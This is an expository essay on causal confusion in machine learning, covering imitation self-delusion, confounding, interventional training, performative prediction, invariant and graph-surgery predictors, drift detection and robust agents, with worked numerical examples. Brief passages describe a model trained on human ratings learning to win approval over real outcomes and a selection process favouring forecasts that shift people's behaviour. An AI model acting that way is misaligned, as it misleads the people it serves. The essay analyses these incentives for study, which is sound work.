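That was correct for the expert, whose choice depended on the news. The model's choice depended on nothing but a random draw, so

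P(left road open | do(go left)) = 0.5

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the same structure in a puzzle about two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. They call the mistake self-delusion. Their solution is to treat the model's actions as interventions and its observations as ordinary evidence, so that the model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

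The correct calculation depends on the causal graph, which the record of trips does not contain. If a road crew waited to see which way each driver turned and then opened that road, the record would look the same, but going left really would guarantee that the left road was open.

The error can persist over many choices. Another of Ortega and colleagues' examples has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that knows these figures, but not which machine is best, plays twenty rounds by imitating the expert. When it treated its own choices as the expert's, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in each of three runs.

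Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. The best machine fails 25% of the time and the others 75%, so the loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model also counts its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.10, or six. The odds therefore double, and the model assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best each time it plays that machine and loses.

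A similar mistake can occur when someone asks a model for the actions that preceded a good result. Suppose a mountain road takes one hour in dry weather and three in rain, a valley road always takes two, and it rains on 60% of days. The drivers in the record chose without knowing the weather. Every one-hour trip used the mountain road, so a model that imitates the one-hour trips will always take it and average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 hours, which is slower than the valley road. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is an action and gives no information about hidden conditions such as the weather.

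They apply the same analysis to language models, using an invented conversation in a fast-food restaurant. The program says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer corrects it to tacos, and the program agrees, but it returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. A language model predicts each word from all the earlier ones, including its own. A model trained only on human text treats its own guess about the menu as if it came from someone who had read the menu. If people later train another model on its output, that model will learn the mistake as a fact.

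A model can avoid self-delusion when its observations reveal the hidden fact, as a road sign would, because conditioning on its choice and intervening on that choice then give nearly the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be true in many practical settings.

Where it is not, Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training. The model chooses an action and carries it out, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what he would have done. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, so the model learns how an expert would continue after the model's own mistakes. Stored demonstrations cannot replace the expert. If the model goes left on a trip where the recorded expert went right, the record does not show what would have happened next. A recording of another trip on which the expert went left does not fill the gap, because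 a different road may have been open that day. The researchers describe learning to act from demonstrations alone as an open problem and say the bias remains no matter how much data there is.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light and self-delusion as special cases of hidden confounding, with the road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light. For a developer, though, it matters whether the model's inputs include the cause. A pedestrian is visible in the camera image, so a better model might learn to use that information, but no amount of training on the two-road trips will let a model detect which road is open.

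### More data of the same kind

In 2022, AI safety researchers extended this concern to large models in general. They argued that training bigger models on more static data (data collected in advance), or on more varied static data, would not be enough to remove causal confusion.

Their example is a model that predicts whether someone will buy ice cream from whether he is wearing shorts. The model cannot see the weather. On days when he wears shorts, he buys ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it is not. If s is the share of sunny days among his days in shorts, then

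P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

The answer is 77% in a town where s is 80% and 44.5% in a town where s is 30%. If a developer trains the model on equal numbers of days in shorts from each town, it will learn the average, about 61%, which is 16 points off in both places. Ten times as much data from the same two towns would give the same 61%. The model could get both right if each case were labeled with its town. Without those labels, its forecasts will suit a new town only if the mix of sunny and cloudy days there matches the training data.

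The error is of another kind if someone uses the model to decide what to do. Imagine an ice-cream seller in the first town who gives away shorts to wear every day. People there used to choose shorts mainly when it was sunny, but now they wear them in all weathers. If half of all days are sunny, and nothing else affects both clothes and purchases, then

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.575

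The model forecasts 77%, but the seller gets 57.5%. If shorts don't affect appetite, he would have sold just as much without giving any away.

One objection is that a large model has many other inputs, which may reveal the hidden variable. Suppose that people in shorts wear sunglasses on 95% of sunny days and 5% of other days, regardless of what they buy. For someone in shorts and sunglasses, the correct forecasts are 89% in the first town and 83% in the second, so a model trained on both can be nearly right in each. The gap between the towns shrinks from 32.5 points to 6, or to 10 for someone without sunglasses. A network that learns from text or video may find hundreds of such clues, which together may identify the weather almost perfectly. The researchers replied that a model can construct hidden variables to explain static data, but those data alone cannot show whether they are the right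 ones. Clues can also fail in the way the wet lawn did. If the seller gives away sunglasses as well, they no longer indicate sun.

Some also expect larger models to stop relying on misleading shortcuts without being corrected. The real cause explains many more patterns than a shortcut such as the brake light does, so a model that has to account for very varied data may do best by representing the cause.

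Yue and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained models with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of a data set of more than 8,300 hours of play. They report that models with more parameters and more data relied more consistently on the causes of the players' actions. Models markedly copied past actions when trained with little data and without a separate component for turning the network's output into key presses. Deeper networks with more data also learned more causal rules in a simple artificial problem, though only for some types of causal reasoning.

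This result applies to cases like the brake light, because players usually react to things on the screen. It does not show that scale helps when the cause is missing from the input, as with the two roads. The data were also not entirely passive. Less than 1% came from sessions in which a model played and a person took over whenever it got stuck, which gave examples of how to recover from a model's mistakes.

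Yue and colleagues built two simple games for testing and averaged three attempts at each. Skill at the games themselves rose less regularly with size.

| Parameters | Seconds to finish a hovercraft lap | Hits made minus hits received in a shooting game |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

The largest model shot best but was no faster round the course than a model a quarter of its size. Larger models also take longer to compute each action, a handicap in a fast game that is unrelated to causal reasoning.

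Unlike the ice-cream model, language models also learn from text that describes causes explicitly. People have written that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes tides, and they have explained how to run a controlled trial. Most people know these things from reading and have never run a trial themselves. A model trained on gardening books could presumably answer that a hose does not bring rain. Choosing between the two causal graphs required this kind of knowledge, which the table of wet and dry days could not provide.

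Sceptics doubted that models would apply such knowledge reliably. A model may explain confounding correctly when asked and still rely on a confounded pattern when it acts. Even a model that knows the method also needs the right measurements to use it. A statistician who saw only shorts and ice-cream sales would know that the weather might be a confounder, but could not calculate the 57.5% without weather records or an experiment.

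### Training by interaction

The 2022 argument assumed that models would learn mostly from static data, with a little additional training afterwards. The forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* agrees that relying on static data is a problem but is more optimistic about solving it. A model that interacts with users needs to know P(outcome | do(action)), and static text teaches it only P(outcome | observation). The post suggests that developers may have been scaling the wrong thing, and that progress should continue if models learn to predict the results of their own interactions.

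One commenter replied that learning to act requires reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely, and that this needs far more data than learning from text. The commenter also noted that a paper cited in the post, on how models that predict an environment's future improve with size, measured only prediction error on a fixed data set. This matters because in De Haan and colleagues' Pong results, the model with the lower prediction error played worse.

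The post's writer did not know whether any laboratory was already training models through interaction. Leading developers now do this on a large scale with reinforcement learning, in which a model might write a program, run it, and check whether it passes a set of tests. The assumption that frontier models learn almost entirely by watching is therefore out of date. Reinforcement learning gives them data about the consequences of their own actions, which the recordings in de Haan and colleagues' experiments lacked. A driving model that brakes only when the light is on would crash in its first practice session, and training would penalize it.

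But interaction corrects only the errors that show up in practice. Suppose that a model hands out shorts on thousands of days in the first town and learns the correct figure of 57.5%. In another town, where only 20% of all days are sunny, the figure is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.38

The model has learned an interventional probability for the wrong town, and if it still can't observe the weather, its estimate will be nearly 20 points too high. Unlike a model that can only watch, it can experiment in the new town. After 100 days of giving out shorts, the standard error of its estimate would be about 5 points, small enough to reveal the mistake. Whether 100 trials are acceptable depends on the harm they could do. Giving out shorts is harmless, but trying drugs on a patient to see which one works can injure the patient.

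What a model learns also depends on what its training rewards. Developers often train a chatbot with scores from people who compare its answers, so the model learns how an answer affects the score. If the answer recommends a treatment, the people scoring it usually can't see whether a patient who takes the treatment recovers. The training therefore teaches the model P(approval | do(answer)) rather than P(recovery | do(treatment)), which is what the patient needs.

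### Answers that affect events

Reinforcement learning deliberately rewards a model for the effects of its actions. A developer can also do this by accident while trying to reward accuracy. If the moisture service compared forecasts on the readings it already has, it would keep the stable forecast, 6.67. If it instead published 6.67 for one month and 6 for another, then kept the one with the lower error, it would keep 6, because publishing 6 gets the gardener to water more, which makes the moisture easier to predict.

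Nobody at the service meant to influence the gardener, but the selection rule still favours whichever forecast changes the garden in a way that makes it more predictable. This is a hidden incentive to shift the data. It is absent if the service compares unpublished forecasts on existing readings, because those forecasts can't have affected the readings. The consequences are trivial with a lawn and two forecasts, but an automated search through millions of possible models has far more chances to find one that lowers its error by changing people's behaviour.

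*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to remove this incentive. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given a fixed set of data. Its training must not reward, penalize, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as the moisture service's second test, which chose between saved versions by their error after release. Developers may add what happened after an answer to the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary observation.

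A predictor can ignore these consequences in training and still forecast them. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat its own released answers as interventions. It must be able to estimate the probability of an event y, given information x, if the system releases the answer q:

Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Releasing an answer may change the predictor's estimates for later events but not for earlier ones. If a weather service announces a 90% chance of rain, people may cancel picnics, but the announcement is not evidence that a storm formed the day before. Ortega and colleagues treated the imitator's choice of box the same way.

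They would also store most text as a record that somebody said something, not as a fact. For example, the training data would record that a restaurant's program reported that there were cheeseburgers, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether there were any. A false claim could then enter the data without the training process treating it as true.

An answer that affects the event it describes should still be right once people have heard it. Bengio and colleagues express this as a condition on q:

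q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

For the biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast, only q = 75% meets the condition. Other situations have several solutions. Suppose that depositors leave their money in a bank if the published chance of its failure is below 30%, and otherwise withdraw it. The true chance of failure is 5% if they leave their money in and 90% if they withdraw it. A published forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be correct. We can't choose between them on accuracy, although the depositors would prefer 5%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program around the predictor, and that program must follow explicit criteria that people can inspect.

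If no answer meets the condition, that program may release the one that comes closest, which could go badly. Suppose engineers will repair a bridge if the published chance of collapse is at least 50%, which reduces the chance to 10%. Otherwise they do nothing, and the chance is 80%. No published forecast can then be accurate. In whole percentages, the closest is 49%, which is 31 points too low, while 50% would be 40 points too high. If the program publishes 49%, the engineers won't repair the bridge, and the chance of collapse will stay at 80%.

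The design includes a safety check that blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk of giving no answer. The check might still let the 49% forecast through, because if the engineers also do nothing when they hear no forecast, the chance of collapse is 80% either way. The system would need a further criterion, such as preferring the answer that leads to the least harm, and Bengio and colleagues do allow the surrounding program to use safety in choosing between answers. A simpler solution is to publish two forecasts, an 80% chance of collapse without repairs and a 10% chance with them, which both remain correct whatever the engineers decide. A hospital could do the same for treated and untreated patients.

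Bengio and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that harmful plans require many coordinated errors, which would be rare by chance, and that training doesn't directly favour them. But they don't measure either quantity in a working system, and they give only a list of requirements for the method of sorting facts from claims. They also set aside harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse correct answers.

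Even a predictor that meets all these requirements has to learn how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, then adding the results to the training data. They also assume that future events arise from the same mechanisms as some past ones. That seems reasonable when predicting how a gardener who has read forecasts for years will respond to another. The response to the first widely trusted forecast of a bank's failure would be harder to predict, because there would be no earlier record of how depositors react to one.

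## Building predictors that withstand intervention

The simplest protection against an intervention is to record it and give the record to the model as an input. Suppose the gardener who waters on a random half of days keeps a log. On days without watering, the rule "wet means rain, dry means no rain" is right 95% of the time. On watered days the grass gives no information about rain, so the best guess is "no rain", which is right 70% of the time. A model that uses both the log and the grass can be right on 82.5% of days overall.

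Without the log, the old rule is right on 62.5% of days. A model refitted to the half-watered lawn, still without the log, is right on 70%. It puts the chance of rain at only 0.44 when the grass is wet, so it predicts "no rain" every day. Adding the log to the refitted model raises its accuracy to 82.5% and lowers its log loss from 0.49 to 0.40.

A developer can't get this benefit in advance by adding a "watered" column to the record of the unwatered lawn. Suppose the model has the form

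log-odds of rain = a + b × wet + c × watered + d × wet × watered

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(rain)/P(no rain), and "wet" and "watered" are each 1 or 0. The old record determines a = −3.79 and b = 5.89. It gives no information about c and d, because "watered" is 0 on every day and both terms drop out. To forecast 0.30 on a watered day, c + d would have to be −2.94. Training that penalizes large coefficients will leave both at zero, and the model will go on forecasting 0.89 with the hose running in plain view.

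Someone who knows that the hose wets the grass in any weather and has no effect on clouds can estimate the chance of rain on watered days without data from those days, by using the 0.30 from the old record. But she also has to know how the gardener decides when to water. If he waters on every rainless day and only then, the chance of rain is 0 on watered days and 1 on unwatered days, so 0.30 would be wrong. A model trained on his log would predict rain correctly every day until he changed his habits.

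This remedy also requires that whoever makes the prediction can see the action. A trader knows her own orders, but the funds that lost money in August 2007 did not know what their competitors were about to sell.

### Inputs that keep the same relation to the target

If nobody can record the action, a developer can look for an invariant predictor, whose inputs keep the same relation to the target across a stated set of changes. Invariant causal prediction, a method by Jonas Peters and co-authors, searches for such inputs in data from several environments. It assumes that the target's relation to its direct causes stays the same as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. The method tests whether the target's relation to each subset of the inputs is the same in all environments, then keeps only the inputs shared by every subset that passes.

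Suppose the target is a slippery path and the available inputs are rain and the wet lawn.

| Inputs | Chance of a slippery path, nobody waters | Chance when he waters on a random half of days | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.53 | No |
| Rain | 0.76 with rain, 0.04 without | 0.78 with rain, 0.42 without | No |
| Wet lawn | 0.80 if wet, 0 if dry | 0.80 if wet, 0 if dry | Yes |
| Both | 0.80 if wet, 0 if dry | 0.80 if wet, 0 if dry | Yes |

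The wet lawn is the only input that appears in both passing subsets, so the method correctly selects it. If the target is rain and the wet lawn is the only input, the lawn fails the test, but the empty subset passes because it rains on 30% of days in both environments. The resulting predictor forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day.

The environments must differ in the right way. With records from two unwatered summers, every subset would pass, including the empty one, so the method would select nothing. It can also go wrong if the records omit one of the target's direct causes.

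Testing subsets is impractical for images, where a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), by Martin Arjovsky and co-authors, instead trains a network to turn the inputs into a representation, which a classifier then uses to make predictions. Training minimizes the total error over all environments while requiring that the same classifier be the best one in each. A representation that preserves the lawn's wetness violates this requirement, because the best forecast for a wet lawn is 0.89 in one environment and 0.44 in the other.

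Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the theoretical case for such methods. If people may set the inputs to any values but leave the target's mechanism alone, a predictor that uses all the target's direct causes, with their true effects, has the lowest worst-case error. But most users will not meet the worst case. If the gardener waters on a random share w of days, the old rule is right on

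95% − 65% × w

of them. It beats the 70% of the invariant predictor until w reaches 38%.

### Removing one mechanism from the calculation

Both methods discard unstable inputs, but the graph surgery estimator, by Subbaswamy and colleagues, can sometimes use them. The estimator needs data from only one environment, but the developer must supply the causal graph and mark the mechanisms that may vary. It then predicts as if someone had set the unstable variables directly, which removes their usual mechanisms from the calculation.

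In the lung cancer example, doctors' readiness to prescribe aspirin to smokers varies between hospitals, and the record does not show who smokes. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, 18% of smokers and 2% of others, and that half of all patients smoke. Among patients taking aspirin, 60% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 5% of those without it. For a patient in pain despite aspirin, the estimator gives

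P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

This figure does not depend on who gets aspirin, whereas an ordinary conditional forecast does. If doctors at one hospital give aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of others, then 16.4% of aspirin takers have cancer, and the forecast rises to 0.70. A model trained there would forecast 13 points too high at a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. However, 0.70 is correct at the first hospital, so the stable forecast is 13 points too low there.

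The estimator can even handle a change in the target's own mechanism, for which no set of inputs gives a stable conditional forecast. If the cancer rate itself varies, the estimator drops the 10% too:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 0.92

This probability is correct only where half of all patients have cancer. It may still be useful for ranking patients, but a doctor should not read it as a patient's actual risk of cancer.

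When variables share hidden common causes, the data may not determine the interventional probability. The algorithm therefore tries every subset of the remaining inputs and, among those that make the probability computable from the data, keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if no subset makes it computable, no stable estimator of this kind exists.

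They tested the surgery estimator on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, predicting demand from the weather. In each of two years, they held out each season in turn and trained on the other three, which gave eight test cases. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three cases and did worse than ordinary regression in four. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts up to a chosen size, was best or joint best in the other five. The graph was a guess, so the mixed results may be due to errors in it, as well as to seasons too similar for a stable predictor to have an advantage.

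### The dispute over causal features

Nastl and Hardt ran the largest test of whether causal inputs help in new domains. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. Drawing on published research and their own judgment, they labelled an input "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider group, "arguably causal", added inputs that might affect the target and inputs where the effect might run in both directions. For diabetes, they labelled 4 of 25 inputs causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They labelled obesity arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

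The main comparison included about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within sampling error. In all five tasks with identified effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks, and IRM did no better than standard models given the arguably causal inputs.

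One could object that the causal models had too little information. In seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies for gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method, on eight of these data sets.

| Inputs | Familiar domains | New domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
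| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Almost all of the difference is between the narrow causal set and the wider one. The clearly non-causal inputs add only 0.3 points in new domains, but they do no harm, which is enough to weaken the case for removing them.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks with especially large gaps. Many inputs labeled causal had the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task, while many labeled non-causal had little or none. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders, so Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed, not that causal predictors generalize badly.

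They also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins. A target y depends on a causal input x and on other inputs r through a factor s:

y = ax + s × (b · r) + noise

In training s is 1, and in the test it is either 1 or −1. The model with all inputs predicts better when s stays at 1, but the causal model does better when s flips to −1. The simulation shows how a reversal affects the two models, but it doesn't show that non-causal relations are the ones likely to reverse.

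It can also show how much the relation must change before dropping r helps. If there is a single r, and r and the noise each have variance 1, the squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² for the full model and 1 + s² for the causal one. Dropping r therefore reduces the error only if s falls below 0.5, meaning the relation loses more than half its strength.

The reanalysis supports the theory well but is less useful to developers. Nastl and Hardt chose their causal inputs by reading the literature and consulting a medical practitioner, which is about as much as most developers could do. If those methods do not find stable inputs, a theorem about the true causes is hard to use.

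### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders whose frequency differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps. When such a confounder shifts, the inputs, the target and the relation between them can all change, so there may be no stable relation between the recorded variables.

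Suppose that in one town an input averages 0 and the outcome averages 10, while in another the input averages 10 and the outcome 0. Within each town, the outcome rises by 0.5 for every unit of the input. A line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Giving the model each town's average input corrects the slope:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × input − 1.5 × town's average input

The forecast will also be right in a third town if the confounder moves the input and the outcome in the same proportions there. Non-causal inputs can help in the same way if they indicate the state of the confounder, as sunglasses indicated the weather in the ice-cream model. Reddy and colleagues found that adding such inputs reduced the error in simulations.

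Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. *When Shifts Happen*, a version of their work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports 81% accuracy in new domains for a plain neural network and 65% for IRM. It also states a theorem that, when a hidden confounder shifts and affects both inputs and target, the information in a model's predictions equals the information its representation carries about the target within environments, minus whatever the classifier fails to use.

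The theorem seems too strong. Its proof infers from the causal graph which of two dependencies is larger, but a graph shows only which variables may be dependent. This graph allows a case where the environment almost determines an input and that input almost determines the target. The input is then very informative about the target across environments but adds little information within any one of them.

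The evidence that hidden confounders caused the shifts in these data sets is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues found several kinds of distribution shift together, as a shifting confounder would produce, and asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest candidates. But a state that rewrote its eligibility rules would also change the relation between income and food stamps. Their estimates of concept shift can't be taken literally, because knowing the environment can supply at most one bit of information about a yes-or-no target, and they report about 2.1 for both food stamps and diabetes. The proxy explanation remains plausible, but these measurements are a very weak test of it.

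### Whether new domains resemble interventions

The domains in these benchmarks are mostly different groups of people or places, such as racial groups in the diabetes task and regions of the United States in the food stamps task. Many things differ a little between them, but nobody has deliberately changed an input. Most correlations therefore weaken but survive, just as wet grass still predicts rain when someone waters the lawn one day in ten. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which causal inputs give the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

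Deliberate interventions are often strong and aimed at particular inputs. A loan applicant who wants a better score will change whatever is easiest to change. An input that doesn't cause default is an obvious choice, because changing it needn't affect anything else. The 16 tasks contain no such applicants, so although they are good evidence about moving a model to another state or group of people, they are weak evidence about what happens when someone acts on the inputs.

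Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods do help: predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Both involve a change in treatment or measurement, which makes them much closer to the example of the gardener's hose.

### Learning from a few interventions

A developer who can intervene can test which relations still hold after an intervention, rather than guess. In the lawn example, watering the grass on ten mornings and recording whether it rained would usually be enough to tell whether the chance of rain on those mornings is 30% or 89%.

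Developers often have many ordinary records and only a few from experiments. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, studied how to combine the two. In their artificial data, each case is a point on a picture of a windmill. A yes-or-no variable A determines which blade the point is on, and another, B, determines its distance from the centre. B normally copies A, but in the interventional cases a coin toss sets B. A network must infer both variables from the point's position. Because the blades are twisted, distance is easier to read than blade, so the network learns to use B as a shortcut to A.

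A model trained in the standard way on 39,600 ordinary cases and 400 interventional ones predicted A correctly in 99.97% of ordinary cases but only 58.6% of interventional ones. Always guessing the more common value of A would be right 60% of the time. Giving the 400 interventional cases as much total weight as the ordinary ones raised accuracy on interventional cases to 68.7%.

A simple linear example shows why a few interventions have little effect on standard training. Suppose a model estimates A from one noisy reading of A and one of B, where all the variances are 1. With only ordinary data, the best weight on B's reading is 0.333. If 1% of the data come from interventions on B, the best weight is 0.328, and if half do, it is 0.133. If someone always sets B independently of A, the weight should be zero.

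Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, uses the fact that setting B by coin toss makes it independent of A. Training penalizes any statistical dependence between the network's representations of A and B, but only on the interventional cases. A further term encourages each representation to stay informative about its own variable, since uninformative representations would also be independent. The table shows accuracy in predicting A on interventional cases, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for RepLIn with the extra weight on interventional cases.

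| Interventional share of training data | Standard training | With extra weight on interventions | Best of six other methods | RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |

RepLIn achieves most of its gain once 5% of the data are interventional, which is encouraging if experiments are expensive. But without the extra weight, it reached only 67.5% when 1% of the data were interventional. The method also requires knowing which cases are interventional, which variable someone set, and what normally causes that variable. Sreekumar and Boddeti report that RepLIn also improves on standard training for face photographs and online comments.

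### What experiments cost

The difference in the lawn example is easy to detect because it is so large. A trial needs about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a treatment lowers a risk from 30% to 28%. The trader would also need many random orders to detect a small effect.

In medicine, withholding treatment at random to keep a predictor accurate may kill patients. At the hospital where 40% of flagged patients die without treatment and 20% die with it, leaving a random 5% of 1,000 flagged patients untreated would lead to about 10 more deaths. The estimate from those 50 patients would still have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Doctors can justify randomizing when they don't know which option is better, but they can't here because they know that treatment halves the death rate.

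Some designs are less harmful. A hospital could randomize only patients close to the treatment threshold, for whom the benefit is most in doubt, though it would learn little about anyone else. A health service could introduce a score in a random half of its clinics first, which would provide the comparison group that Scotland lacked for SPARRA.

The results of a small experiment may also not hold for a large action. If impact follows the square-root law with the trader's figures, buying 0.01% of daily volume raises the price by 0.02%. Scaling this up in proportion would predict that buying 1% raises the price by 2%, but the true figure is 0.20%. Similarly, a training course may help 50 jobseekers find work, partly by moving them ahead of others who want the same jobs. If everyone takes the course, that part of the benefit disappears. People may also need time to learn a rule, so a two-week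 trial of the employer's wet-lawn bonus could end before anyone thought of using the hose.

### Finding out whether the model caused the drift

A developer who hasn't run an experiment in advance can still watch for changes in the data and retrain. Standard drift detectors detect a change but don't identify its cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for drift caused by the model's own predictions. The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides the range of an input into bands, predicts "yes" in some and "no" in the others, and swaps the two after a fixed number of cases. It then compares how the number of cases in each band changes under each prediction. Changes that follow the swaps suggest that the predictions are causing the drift, since the effects of an outside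 cause, such as the weather, should not follow them.

The moisture service could do something similar by alternating forecasts of 4 and 8. For the gardener whose mean moisture is 10 − 0.5θ, the readings would average 8 after the low forecast and 6 after the high one. A dry spell would lower both averages but not change the difference between them.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which a matching prediction made similar cases more common. The method detected this effect more often when the pattern stayed in place longer before each swap. It often missed weak effects and did worse when the ordinary model continued to handle some cases. In streams with no such effect, it raised a false alarm between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the settings. They call this promising, but the statistical test's nominal threshold was 1%.

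The method has not been tested on a real data stream with confirmed drift of this kind, because its developers knew of none. It also requires a period of deliberately arbitrary predictions. That would probably be acceptable for a film recommendation service, but it would not be for a bank or an intensive care unit.

Retraining suits some kinds of drift better than others, so it matters what caused the drift. If rain becomes more common, a refitted model will be right for as long as the new climate lasts. But if the model's own predictions cause the drift, repeated refitting has been proven to settle on a stable model only for cases where people respond weakly enough to the predictions.

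Retraining also fails when the relation changes again before the new model comes into use. For example, a forecaster might refit the model every January to the previous year's data, while the gardener waters on every rainless day, but only in alternate years.

| Year | Gardener | Rule learned from the previous year | Right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Waters on every rainless day | Wet means rain, dry means no rain | 28.5% of days |
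| 3 | Does not water | Dry means rain, wet means no rain | 5% of days |
| 4 | Waters on every rainless day | Wet means rain, dry means no rain | 28.5% of days |

The model refitted to year 2 learns that a dry lawn means rain, which is true only until the gardener stops watering. A forecaster who kept the original rule would be right on 28.5% of days while the gardener watered and 95% after the watering stopped. One who ignored the grass would be right on 70% of days every year. A log of the watering would have prevented the problem.

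### What robustness implies about an agent

All these remedies need causal information, which can come from a known mechanism, a causal graph, data from several environments or an experiment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough set of interventions must have causal information in some form.

The agent sees some variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and its own. A local intervention changes one variable regardless of the others' values, for example by setting it to a value, shifting it or reversing it. The interventions considered are local interventions and mixtures of them, in which different local interventions happen with given probabilities.

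For almost all such decision problems, if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the variables relevant to its utility. The model is exact at zero regret, and for small δ the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. When regret is above zero, weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

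The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent guesses whether it has rained, earns 1 for a correct guess, and can't see the lawn. It guesses "no rain", because the chance is below one half. Now suppose we tell it that someone makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. An optimal agent switches to "rain" at p = 0.286, which is where

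p + (1 − p) × P(rain) = 0.5

Solving this for P(rain) gives 0.30. An agent that can see the lawn should stop treating wet grass as a sign of rain once the gardener waters on more than 38% of days, and this threshold gives an equation for how rain affects the grass. Other mixtures give the remaining figures. We can also tell the direction of the causal arrow from the agent's choices. If we tell the agent that the gardener waters every day, it would guess "no rain" if it understood the lawn and "rain" if it believed wet grass causes rain.

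The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't see. Some change in the environment must also alter the best decision, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. The agent may know which intervention has taken place, which makes the theorem stronger because even an agent with that advantage needs the causal information.

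The result shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, which somebody could extract by questioning the agent about enough interventions. It does not show that the agent stores anything like a graph, or that any existing AI system has such a model. The result assumes far more than good performance in a handful of new domains, so it doesn't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's findings. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would have learned part of the causal model, but they don't establish how much.

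The theorem also doesn't establish whether a given kind of training can produce a robust agent. If the training data fit two causal models that require different decisions, no method can guarantee low regret under both. The record of the unwatered lawn is an example of such data.

Finally, the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables that the agent's utility depends on. Someone who guesses the weather meets this condition, but the trader and the moisture service do not. Richens and Everitt use the condition mainly to simplify the proofs, so they expect the result to extend to such cases, but they leave that to future work.
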